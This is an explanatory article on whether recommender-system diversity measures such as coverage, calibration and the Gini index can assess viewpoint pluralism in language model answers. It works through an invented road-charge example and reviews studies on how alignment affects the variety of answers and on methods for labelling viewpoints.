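# Using recommender diversity metrics to measure viewpoint pluralism in language model answers

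## What do recommender metrics measure, and what is a pluralistic answer?

Recommender systems decide which films, songs, books or news stories a website shows each person. Their builders measure how well a list suits the person's taste, how varied it is, how much of the catalogue the system recommends to anyone, and whether the mix matches some target. More recently, researchers working on language models (the systems behind chatbots) have begun to study written answers in a similar way. People disagree about many of the questions they ask chatbots, and an answer can show that disagreement or hide it. *Pluralistic alignment* is work on making models represent a range of human values and perspectives instead of a single averaged one.

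Recommender diversity metrics predate measures of pluralism in language model answers by nearly two decades, but it is not obvious that they apply to those answers. An opinion in the middle of a paragraph has no label or clear boundaries, unlike a film, which is a separate item with a genre label. Whether the metrics apply also depends on what each field means by its terms.

### From accurate lists to varied ones

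A recommender uses a *catalogue* of all the items it could offer and a *user profile*, which records what one person has watched, bought or rated. It predicts how much the user will like each item (the item's *relevance*) and displays the top ten or so in ranked order. *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* (Ziegler, McNee and colleagues, 2005) describes collaborative filtering, the most common way to predict relevance at the time. One version finds people whose past ratings resemble the user's, then uses their ratings of items the user has not yet seen to predict how the user would rate them.

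The usual test of a recommender hides part of a person's history and counts how many of the hidden items appear in the recommended list. A recommender can do very well on this test with a rather poor list. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) explains why, using the example of someone who has played 70 romance films and 30 action films. Without any other information, the most accurate strategy is to recommend romance every time, which is right about 70% of the time. Guessing romance and action at random in the proportion 70 to 30 is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Information about individual films may not make the list more balanced. Steck estimated from a public set of film ratings that the top film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as the tenth. This person chooses romance 2.33 times as often as action, so even the tenth romance is a more likely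 choice than the top action film, and a list of ten would contain only romance.

Ziegler and colleagues had noticed the same thing in bookselling. A customer who has bought many books by Hermann Hesse may get five more as recommendations, each an excellent guess, even if the customer also likes historical novels and travel writing. They reordered lists of recommended books to make the topics less alike and tested the result on more than 2,100 people. Average accuracy fell but satisfaction rose, especially for one common type of collaborative filtering. A year later, *Being accurate is not enough* (2006) argued that a narrow focus on accuracy had harmed the field. By 2016, *Diversity, serendipity, novelty, and coverage* (Kaminskas and Bridge) could survey a whole family of "beyond-accuracy" goals.

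In most of this literature, diversity means how different the items in one list are from each other. The common measure, *intra-list diversity*, is the average distance between pairs of items, where distance might mean a difference in genre, author or topic. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach, 2010) defines *catalogue coverage* as the share of available items that are recommended over some period, so a shop that only recommends its bestsellers scores low. Calibration concerns the proportions in a list, so Steck's film-watcher should see about seven romances and three action films. (Elsewhere in machine learning, calibration means how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right.) *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) reports that calibration improved precision and engagement on Spotify's home page, particularly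 for podcasts and other kinds of content that had been getting too little space.

The three measures can easily give different results. Steck points out that with only two genres, the most diverse list would be half romance and half action, which is the wrong mix for this viewer. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) note in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers on the method, that calibration makes the list less diverse for someone who has only ever watched one kind of film. The result also depends on whether one measures a single person's list or everybody's lists together. Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023), in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*, cite an experiment at Spotify in which personalised recommendations made individual listeners' podcast streams 11.5% less diverse but also made the streams differ more from one another, so the diversity of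 all the streams together rose by almost 6%.

Much of the early case for recommender diversity metrics was about keeping customers happy. A list of ten romance films may bore people, but it doesn't mislead them about what films exist. A one-sided answer to a political question may well mislead the reader about what people think, so a metric that is good enough for film lists could still be too crude for answers.

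### The road-charge example

This example uses invented figures to illustrate the measures. The residents of a city are divided among five *viewpoints* on the question "Should the city charge drivers to enter its centre?" A viewpoint is a distinct position on a contested question that some people hold. Three possible answers, X, Y and Z, are made up of *statements*. A statement is the smallest stretch of text that expresses one viewpoint. The last three columns of the table show the statement counts for each answer.

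| Viewpoint | Residents who hold it | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1: yes, a charge would cut traffic and clean the air | 40% | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| V2: no, it would fall hardest on people with little money | 30% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| V3: only once public transport is good enough to replace the car | 15% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| V4: no, shops in the centre would lose customers | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| V5: a charge is too weak, and the centre should close to private cars | 5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

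The six statements in Z all use different words, though every one of them expresses V1.

Y could be called the most pluralistic answer because it includes every viewpoint. But it gives the 5% who want to close the centre to cars as much room as the 40% who want the charge, so a reader who knew nothing about the city might conclude that opinion there splits evenly five ways. X gives the most room to the most common viewpoint and puts the top three in the right order, but it omits two viewpoints that 15% of residents hold between them. Z does not look pluralistic at all, yet a program that compared only the wording of its statements could give it a respectable score for variety. Two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether X or Y is better, because they want different things from an answer.

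People who choose content for a living have the same difficulty. In *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve people at a Dutch public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, and asked them to pick a diverse selection of five items from a list of fifteen. Ideas of diversity varied greatly even among these fairly similar institutions. Vrijenhoek and colleagues concluded that a standard definition is unlikely to emerge, and that it is more useful to say clearly what diversity means in a particular system. Twelve interviews are a small base for such a general conclusion, but the road-charge example also supports it, because the question has no answer until someone supplies a definition.

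### Three definitions of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) provides the generally used definitions of pluralism for language models. *Alignment* is the effort to make a model act in line with human intentions and values. Developers do much of this by training the model on people's ratings of its answers. Sorensen and colleagues object that this fits the model to an average preference and treats the differences between people as noise. They propose three ways a model could be pluralistic instead.

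A model has *Overton pluralism* if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones, which someone can conclusively verify or which an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would accept. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may then impose further limits, such as for safety. To find the window, one could survey people, group similar replies into clusters, and poll again to see which clusters have enough support.

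Y meets this definition if all five viewpoints count as reasonable. It is unclear whether the 5% of residents who hold V5 amount to a significant swath, because the roadmap proposes a minimum level of support without fixing the number. If the minimum were 10%, V5 would fall outside the window and Y should not include it, unless the evidence for V5 justified its inclusion. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, where an answer makes a weakly supported position look as strong as its rivals. They suggest reporting how much support or certainty each position has, so Y would be a better answer if it gave the percentages.

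*Steerable pluralism* is a model's ability to answer faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture, a school of thought or a particular value. If a user asks for the case in favour of the charge, Z is a good answer and Y is a bad one. The roadmap mentions stereotyping as a risk, because a broad label can hide differences among the people it covers. Somebody also has to decide which perspectives a model should refuse to adopt.

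*Distributional pluralism* is a property of many answers, not of one. A model has it, with respect to a named population, if it is as likely to give each response as that population is. If such a model is asked the road-charge question a thousand times, it will argue for V1 in about 400 replies and for V5 in about 50. A model can therefore satisfy the definition while taking a single side in every reply, as long as about 40% of its replies are like Z. A reader can't tell from Z alone whether the model meets that condition. A model that gave Y every time would fail, because V5 would get a fifth of all the statements when only a twentieth of residents hold it. Sorensen and colleagues accept that the Overton and distributional aims may conflict and that one model may not be able to meet every definition. They also admit that a distributional model will express harmful opinions as often as people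 hold them, that someone has to choose the population, and that for many open-ended questions there may be no figures to match.

### Does alignment narrow the range?

Sorensen and colleagues worried that alignment might reduce distributional pluralism. A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, which pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies in that text. If three in ten of the people who discuss a question online answer "no", the model does best by giving "no" a probability of about 0.3. Developers then align the model by training it further on example answers and human ratings, and nothing in this second stage rewards it for keeping those proportions.

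"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" tested how alignment affects the match between models' answers and people's. It gave models multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and a 120-item personality questionnaire, then compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread among people. It used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Alignment increased the distance from US survey answers from 0.36 to 0.52 for the seven-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The distance between Japan and the United States was 0.26, so even before alignment these models were further from the American public than the Japanese public is. Alignment made the match worse in almost every comparison. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-3 on the personality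 questionnaire, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44, though it was unclear which versions of the model OpenAI was then offering.

This is decent evidence that the alignment methods of the time narrowed the spread of answers. It is much weaker evidence about current chatbots, because the models tested are several generations old and chose among fixed options instead of writing their own answers.

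The expected effect on Overton pluralism is less clear. Sorensen and colleagues thought it might emerge if users like it, but that people's preference for assertive answers could work against it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more optimistic view, that ordinary alignment is compatible with Overton pluralism because longer replies typically contain a few different perspectives. However, a reply that contains a few perspectives does not contain all of them.

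Overton pluralism, the definition that most directly fits what a person sees when reading a single answer, has also been studied less than the other two. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) found 29 papers that both pursued one of the three aims and tested it against real human data. Some papers counted more than once, giving 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. The totals depend on Wu and Bodhwani's search rules, but the gap is large.

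### Which measure goes with which definition?

Two of the three definitions of pluralism seem to correspond to recommender measures. Coverage looks like a measure of Overton pluralism if one replaces the catalogue with a list of reasonable viewpoints, the *reference set*, and measures how much of it an answer expresses. Calibration looks like a measure of distributional pluralism if one replaces a person's viewing history with the share of a population that holds each viewpoint, the *reference distribution*. Sorensen and colleagues describe a distributionally pluralistic model as well calibrated to its population. Steerable pluralism has no natural corresponding measure among the three, because faithfulness to a requested perspective is closer to plain relevance.

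The last candidate measure of viewpoint variety is the distance between items. It would be the most convenient of the three because it needs neither a list of viewpoints nor a survey, but it is also the most obviously threatened by Z. Wu and Bodhwani caution that neither the number of views a model generates nor the variety of their wording is enough to establish pluralism in all three senses.

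## What stands in for the item, the list and the catalogue when the output is text?

Coverage, calibration and intra-list diversity are all calculated on items. Using them requires knowing what the items are, which ones make up the list, and what else the system could have offered. These questions hardly come up for a bookshop, whose database lists every book it sells, but they do for a language model, because there is no database of everything it might say about a topic such as road charges.

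Chatbots that recommend books and films are the easiest case. Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, gave two older versions of ChatGPT each user's history with books, music or films, asked for 50 recommendations, and scored the top ten with ordinary recommender measures. ChatGPT could name any title, real or invented, so the researchers used their dataset as the catalogue. They kept a suggestion if it was more than 90% similar to a title in the dataset and discarded the rest, which came to 2,740 suggestions for books, 870 for music and 234 for films. The discarded titles all ranked well below the top ten, so removing them had little effect on the scores.

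Recommender diversity metrics work because one can look up an item by its title, which viewpoints lack. Researchers have rarely applied these metrics directly to the opinions in written answers. They take a single measure from recommender research, or from ecology, where biologists count species in much the same way, and improvise the other parts.

### Cutting text into items

In text, a statement is the closest equivalent of a recommended item. Treating statements as items assumes that text can be divided into pieces that each express one viewpoint. Answers X, Y and Z can be divided neatly, but real prose often can't. For example, an answer to the road-charge question might contain the sentence "Shopkeepers fear losing customers, but people who arrive by bus spend money too." This sentence mentions V4 in order to reject it, and a reader learns that V4 exists but not why anyone believes it.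 Recommenders rarely have this problem, because a site that displays a film has recommended it.

Another example is "The charge is fair if the city spends the money on buses for its poorest districts," which draws on V1, V2 and V3. One could count it as three statements, as one, or as a sixth viewpoint missing from the reference set. Any count needs a rule for such sentences, which is a separate problem from sorting statements into viewpoints.

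Some researchers treat the whole answer as the item. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, choose an attribute that a program can extract from a text, such as how positive a book review is. They define *generative monoculture* as a narrower spread of that attribute in a model's texts than in the human texts the model learned from. They compared reader reviews of 742 books from Goodreads with reviews by five models. The books' average sentiment scores ranged from 0 to 1 in the human reviews, while most were above 0.85 in reviews by the chat version of Meta's Llama 2. Wu and colleagues accept that the choice of attribute is subjective. Sentiment scores can show that criticism of a book has disappeared, but they can't identify which criticisms are missing.

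What one counts as an item can change the result a great deal. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and used another language model to label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. They summarised the labels with an *effective number*:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

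Here p is the share of each label. The effective number equals the number of labels when all are equally common, and it falls as a few labels come to dominate. When the labels are viewpoints, it is 5 for Y, 1 for Z and about 2.7 for X.

The metaphors had an effective number of 6.2. However, 132 of the answers offered several metaphors to choose from, and among the answers that gave just one, the effective number was only 1.9. The answers with several metaphors supply most of the variety when statements are counted, but someone counting whole answers will see them as awkward cases to leave out.

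### Finding a substitute for the catalogue

The reference set is the natural substitute for a catalogue, but someone has to write it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, note that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that many different texts mean the same thing. To avoid listing them all, they describe grouping answers that mean the same, splitting long answers into claims, and comparing a sample of answers with a reference distribution. The results are then only as reliable as the choice of reference.

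The reference set can come from what people have written. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) used 195 New York Times debates, in each of which several invited writers answered the same question. For each debate, they asked five models to write as many different essays as there were human writers. They then used a language model to extract each essay's main argument and judge which arguments overlapped. A typical model's *coverage*, the fraction of distinct human arguments it produced, was only 50–55%. *Validity* is the fraction of a model's viewpoints that belong to the reference set, and here between 48% and 60% of each model's main arguments matched a human one.

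Low validity might mean that the models wrote nonsense, or that the reference set was too small. Each debate had only about five human essays, and a sixth writer could well have made one of the arguments that Kim and colleagues found only in the models' essays. Unlike a shop's catalogue, which lists every film the shop sells, the reference set may leave out perfectly reasonable viewpoints.

Ecologists don't have a complete list of the species in a forest either. They estimate how much they have missed from how many species they have seen only once or twice. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, applied this to language models. They split answers into claims, grouped claims that implied each other, and calculated how complete each sample was:

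sample coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

Here n is the number of claims, f₁ the number of groups with a single claim, and f₂ the number of groups with two. If a sample of 100 claims has 20 groups with one claim and 10 with two, its sample coverage is about 0.80, so roughly a fifth of the model's further claims would belong to new groups. Wright and colleagues then discarded claims from the more complete samples until all the models had the same coverage, and compared their effective numbers of claims.

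This is a sensible way to compare models when nobody has a catalogue. But sample coverage measures how much of a model's own range of views the researchers have seen, regardless of what people believe. A model that only ever argued for V1 would get a perfect score of 1, because the researchers would have seen its whole range.

### One answer, repeated answers and everybody's answers

With text, the list could be the statements in one answer, a set of answers to the same prompt, or all the answers a model gives to all its users. Answers to the same prompt differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A model can do well on one of these lists and badly on another. The table illustrates this with four imaginary models, giving the number of road-charge viewpoints, out of five, that each would express.

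| Imaginary model | In one answer | In many answers to one user | In answers to all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives Y | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Argues for one viewpoint, chosen at random in the residents' proportions | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Argues for whichever viewpoint the user already holds | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Always gives Z | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who looked only at the pooled answers to all users couldn't tell the random model from the one that agrees with everybody. The difference matters to a shopkeeper who holds V4, because the agreeable model will never mention any other view. Whether a user's own views should be the target at all is a separate question. The model that always gives Y is as repetitive as Z, so a test that measured only how much repeated answers differ would give both models the lowest possible score.

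Recommender researchers similarly distinguish *individual diversity*, the variety in one person's list, from *aggregate diversity*, the variety in everyone's lists taken together. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that neither implies the other. *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) gives the example of a system that shows everybody the same very diverse items, which is good for individual diversity but not for aggregate diversity. The two can even move in opposite directions. In the Spotify experiment, personalisation made individual listening less diverse and collective listening more diverse. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports the reverse for Amazon data, where individual consumption became slightly more varied under a recommender called SpectralCF while collective consumption became much more concentrated.

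The simplest measure of aggregate diversity is catalogue coverage, but as *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) points out, it counts an item in full even if only one person ever sees it. Researchers therefore often add the *Gini index*, which economists use for inequality of income. *Diversely Regularized Matrix Factorization for Accurate and Aggregately Diversified Recommendation* (2022) defines it as:

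Gini = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ (2j − N − 1) pⱼ

N is the number of items in the catalogue. With the items in order from least to most recommended, pⱼ is the share of all recommendations that go to item j. The index is 0 if every item gets an equal share and 1 if a single item gets everything. (Di Palma and colleagues report one minus the index, so that higher is better.)

If a model gave X to every resident, the shares in ascending order would be 0, 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The formula multiplies them by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, adds the products and divides by 4, which gives 0.67. Y would score 0 and Z would score 1.

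Two things change when the items are viewpoints. One is that the catalogue is much smaller. Ten films are a tiny part of a catalogue of 2,000, but a single answer like Y covers all five road-charge viewpoints. *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity* (2017) warns that catalogue coverage can mislead when users far outnumber items, which is almost always the case with viewpoints. Suppose a model argues for V1 in 9,996 of 10,000 answers and for each of the other viewpoints once. Its coverage is 100%, and only the Gini index, at just under 1, shows that nearly all the answers argue for the same viewpoint.

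The other difference is that the Gini index treats equal shares as ideal. That may suit a shop that wants to spread its sales evenly, but opinions in a city are not evenly spread. A model that matched the residents exactly, at 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%, would have a Gini index of 0.45, much worse than that of a model that always gave Y. So the index can show that one viewpoint has crowded out the rest, but a lower score is not always better, and one can't use it to assess distributional pluralism without comparing it with the index for the population.

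### Does alignment move variety inside the answer?

Several earlier studies had found that alignment makes a model's answers to the same question more alike. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked whether that variety had disappeared or whether each answer now contained more of it. They suspected that researchers had mistaken models that give the same range of views in every answer for models that give the same single view.

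Lake and colleagues compared the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 before alignment (the *base model*) with its aligned chat version. They also tested the base model with a few example answers in its prompt, which makes it behave more like a chatbot without further training. Each model answered 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from an existing collection, five times each. The researchers measured how alike two answers were by dividing the number of word stems they shared by the number of different stems in the two together.

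Alignment made the answers more alike. Average overlap rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the controversial questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended ones. The example answers raised it less, to 0.23 and 0.24. But the chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long as the base model's on the controversial questions and nearly four times as long on the open-ended ones.

OpenAI's GPT-4 then acted as a *judge*, a language model that scores or labels another model's answers. It labelled each answer to a controversial question "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both sides, and did so consistently across samples. On the open-ended questions, GPT-4 also rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content the chat model's answer contained. The content it left out tended to come from unhelpful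 base answers. Lake and colleagues concluded that alignment had reduced distributional pluralism and increased Overton pluralism.

This is good evidence that variety between answers does not reliably indicate variety within them. It is weaker evidence that the longer answers were pluralistic, because an answer to the road-charge question would count as "both" if it gave only V1 and V2 and left out the other three viewpoints. The test for lost content also used the base model as its reference, so it could not detect a viewpoint that the base model never expressed. Lake and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they tested only English questions and fairly small models.

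Word overlap also has problems, since long answers on the same topic may share more words just because they are long. A workshop version of *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* called for separate measures of variety in meaning and variety in wording. Not every aligned model makes up for repetition with longer answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Lake and colleagues included for comparison, had the highest overlap on the controversial questions (0.45), but its answers were about a quarter as long as the Llama chat model's. The yes/no/both test covered only the Llama models, so it is unclear whether GPT-3.5 Turbo's shorter answers still gave both sides.

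### Sameness across samples and models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that people would get less variety than they expect from asking several chatbots the same question. They gave 25 models 100 real requests with many acceptable answers, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They turned the answers into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and calculated how similar each pair was, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto word for word.

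These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what varied answers would score. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of random pairs of answers, 0.1 to 0.2, only as a guide to the scale, because most such pairs are about different topics. Schaeffer and colleagues took answers from 43 of the original models and examined pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original experiment scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were more similar than varied answers would be, but by much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

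Schaeffer and colleagues also found that about 80% of the metaphors in their own set of 750 compared time to a river. That is repetitive, but people have made the same comparison since antiquity, and neither team had human answers for comparison.

Kim and colleagues did compare models with people, using public debates much closer to the road-charge question. They gave the five models only the debate question, took one typical main argument from each, and compared these with the human essays. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar.

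Some of this gap may come from the method. The newspaper presumably chose writers who would disagree. And if the method allows each essay exactly one main argument, it reduces an essay like Y to something like "there are good points on every side", so five very pluralistic essays would look like a collapse in diversity. But the method can't explain the whole gap, because the models' supporting arguments were repetitive too. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

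Asking for diverse essays and pooling all five models raised coverage of the main arguments that people made to 73.9%. The pool included 98.1% of the arguments made by several people but only 67.8% of those made by only one.

These totals don't show which views go missing. For *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) took eight families of models, before and after the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, and asked them for the best solution to climate change in 64 wordings, 50 times each. A language model extracted key terms from the answers, and the researchers grouped these terms into 48 topics. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher for the large trained models than for the smaller base models. Mentions of alternative economic systems, social and political approaches, and nuclear energy all became less likely. Newer commercial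 models mentioned nuclear energy more often, but social and political approaches even less. A single diversity score would have shown a loss, but not that it fell mostly on proposals to change society.

Peter and colleagues asked for an answer "in a sentence", which leaves little room for more than one solution, and the request for a metaphor also invites just one. Lake and colleagues asked questions that a model could answer by setting out both sides. The findings therefore don't necessarily conflict. Alignment might well narrow a model's choice when it has to give one answer, and also lead it to mention more views when it has space. Testing this would require counting the viewpoints in each answer and in all the repeated answers combined, for the same models and questions.

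Wright and colleagues come closest to combining the two, because they pooled the claims from long answers to 200 differently worded prompts on each topic. They tested 27 models on 155 topics and collected about 70 million claims. In most model families, newer versions made a wider range of claims than older ones. But even the most diverse model, GPT-5, averaged an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for up to 40 web pages from a Google search. Models made a wider range of claims when they could consult search results, and larger models made a narrower range than smaller ones.

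However, many different claims can support the same viewpoint. Adding ten facts about how a road charge works to an answer like Z would raise its effective number of claims, but every statement in it could still support V1.

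## How are viewpoints identified in free text?

The statements in the road-charge example are already labeled V1 to V5, but real answers have to be labeled before anyone can calculate coverage or calibration. Someone has to draw up a list of viewpoints and then decide which of them each piece of text expresses, and a mistake in either step can change the score.

Researchers also differ in what they label. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) sorts the meanings language researchers give to "perspective" into four groups: values and ideologies (the most abstract), sentiments and stances, topics and media frames, and arguments. Someone labelling V1 could therefore record its ideology (environmentalist), its stance (favourable), its topic (traffic) or its argument (that a charge would clean the air).

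A for-or-against label is the easiest to apply, but it treats V2 and V4 as the same viewpoint and has no category for V3. *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Capture Political Viewpoints* (2025) instead defines a viewpoint as a collection of claims that fit together. One viewpoint it describes in the UK immigration debate is that immigration is a management issue, which someone can believe without being for or against immigration. V3 is similar because people who hold it could take either side, depending on the buses.

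### Splitting text into claims

One way to identify viewpoints is to break each text into single claims and then group the claims with the same meaning. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, did this with about 1,200 Reddit discussions. They split the comments into "atomic" opinions, clustered these, and summarised each cluster as one viewpoint. A language model then judged whether an answer implied each summary. Splitting the text first lets a comment with three points count towards three viewpoints.

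Splitting can go wrong when a claim depends on a condition. V3 is the view that a charge is acceptable only once public transport is good enough. If a program splits this into "a charge is acceptable" and "public transport is not good enough", neither part expresses V3. The first looks like support for V1, and the second looks like a complaint about public transport.

One problem with clustering is that two clusters may express the same viewpoint in different words. A reviewer of Mundada and colleagues' work raised this, giving "morally right" and "socially acceptable" as a possible example. Mundada and colleagues replied that human annotators had checked whether clusters were distinct viewpoints or paraphrases, and had preferred their method's clusters to a leading rival's 65.5% of the time. This is evidence that their method is better than the rival, but both could still produce many duplicates.

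Comparing every pair of claims in a large collection takes too much computation. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) extracted 13.6 million claims from public comments on proposed US regulations and matched them to the parts of the rules they concerned and to the agencies' replies. It used embeddings to find likely matches, a second model to score each pair, and a language model to check the promising ones. Embeddings alone had an F1 score of 0.49, where 1 means no missed or false matches, and adding the second model raised it to 0.69. Another language model supplied the correct answers for this test, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but the gap suggests that similarity of meaning is a poor guide to whether two texts address the same point.

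### Clustering sentence embeddings

A method that needs less computation clusters whole sentences instead of claims. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) applied it to book reviews in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*. For each book, they split 1,000 human reviews into sentences, turned each sentence into an embedding and compressed it to five numbers. The clustering program HDBSCAN then formed clusters where many sentences lay close together. It does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance, and it leaves out sentences that belong to no dense group. The researchers could then assign sentences from other reviews, human or generated, to the same clusters.

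This method doesn't need a prewritten list of viewpoints, which is an advantage on a topic that no one has studied before. But leaving out isolated sentences is risky when measuring pluralism. If only a few residents write that the centre should close to private cars, the program may discard V5 as noise, and answers would then not lose marks for omitting it.

Majer and colleagues checked their clusters with an intruder test. They gave GPT-4.1 four sentences from one cluster and one from another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 94.6% of the time in the easiest version and 72.4% in the hardest, where the four sentences were chosen at random from their cluster and the intruder came from the nearest other cluster.

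The clusters therefore had recognisable subjects, but texts in the same cluster could express different viewpoints. When Majer and colleagues read the errors, they found a cluster about lists of books everyone should read, in which one reviewer was puzzled that the book was on such lists and another urged people to read it before they died. The same could easily happen with the road charge. "Poor residents would suffer most from the charge" and "Poor residents would gain most from cleaner air" share a subject and most of their words, but the first expresses V2 and the second supports V1.

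### Checking answers against a fixed list

Another approach starts from a ready-made list and tests whether an answer *entails* each entry, meaning that a reader could reasonably conclude from the answer that the entry is true. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two earlier evaluations, Modular Pluralism and VITAL, that use entailment to detect values from an existing collection. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that this assumes a fixed set of values and doesn't identify the viewpoints people actually hold on a question.

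Values are also too general to separate some viewpoints. V1 and V5 both entail that clean air is worth protecting. They would count as the same viewpoint on a list with that entry, even though people who hold V1 want the charge and people who hold V5 think it is too weak.

The list may also contain duplicates. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) started from ValuePrism, a collection of 218,000 perspectives (values, rights and duties) written by a language model for about 31,000 social situations and later reviewed by people. Only 48.0% of the samples were free of redundant perspectives. That share rose to 90.8% after the researchers removed duplicates and generated new perspectives to fill the gaps. Redundancy matters because a duplicated viewpoint counts twice in an answer's score, whether the answer states it or omits it.

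Fu and colleagues used embeddings to match generated perspectives to those on the list, and found that several often matched the same entry, partly because many perspectives repeated words from the question. They therefore masked those words, accepted a pair only if each was the other's best match, and removed both from further matching. This prevents an entry from being matched twice, but it could cause a new error with an answer like Z. Once one of its six statements is matched to V1, the other five can only match V2 to V5. A similarity threshold should reject those matches, but if it is too low, Z will get credit for viewpoints it never mentions.

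*Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron, 2025) uses a different kind of fixed list. It labels each news article with one of 15 *frames*, the angles from which a story can be told, such as economics, morality or fairness. Frames would separate V2 (fairness) from V4 (economics), which a for-or-against label can't do. A useful viewpoint label probably needs to include both the side taken and the reason. However, the program that assigned the frames was right only 67% of the time on its original test data and 53% on Portuguese news. It was particularly weak on morality and fairness, so it might well miss the frame that distinguishes V2.

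### Asking a judge

A judge can read the whole answer and say which viewpoints it contains, without clustering. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested several of the skills this requires in *PERSPECTRA*. They took 762 short arguments, for and against, on 100 controversial topics from Kialo, a moderated debate website. For each argument, they found related Reddit comments, then had GPT-4o rewrite the argument five times in a similar style, at about 100 words each, which produced 3,810 enriched arguments. All five versions of an argument count as the same opinion, so the researchers knew the right answers without further labelling.

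They set 12 models three tasks, with 500 examples of each:

- *Opinion counting*: how many distinct opinions does a paragraph made of several enriched arguments contain?
- *Opinion matching*: which of the original arguments on the topic does an enriched argument come from?
- *Polarity check*: do most of the arguments in a mixed paragraph support or oppose the proposition?

The table shows results for people and for the four models that did best on at least one task or measure of error. "Right side" means the model chose an argument on the correct side of the debate, even if it was the wrong argument.

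| | Counting: exactly right | Counting: average error | Matching: exactly right | Matching: right side | Polarity: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 0.97 | 72.0% | 80.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.0% | 0.94 | 71.6% | 81.6% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.2% | 1.48 | 85.4% | 95.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 1.38 | 74.8% | 81.2% | 76.4% |
| People | 44.0% | 1.01 | 90.6% | 94.3% | 85.6% |

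Models tended to count too many opinions. All 12 models failed on 47 of the counting examples, and 71.5% of their answers to these were too high, while 24.6% were too low. One paragraph had eight passages but only four opinions, because four of the passages made the same point about schools enforcing conformity and harming pupils' mental health. The models typically counted far more than four, probably because they mistook differences in wording for differences in opinion. They might make the same mistake with Z.

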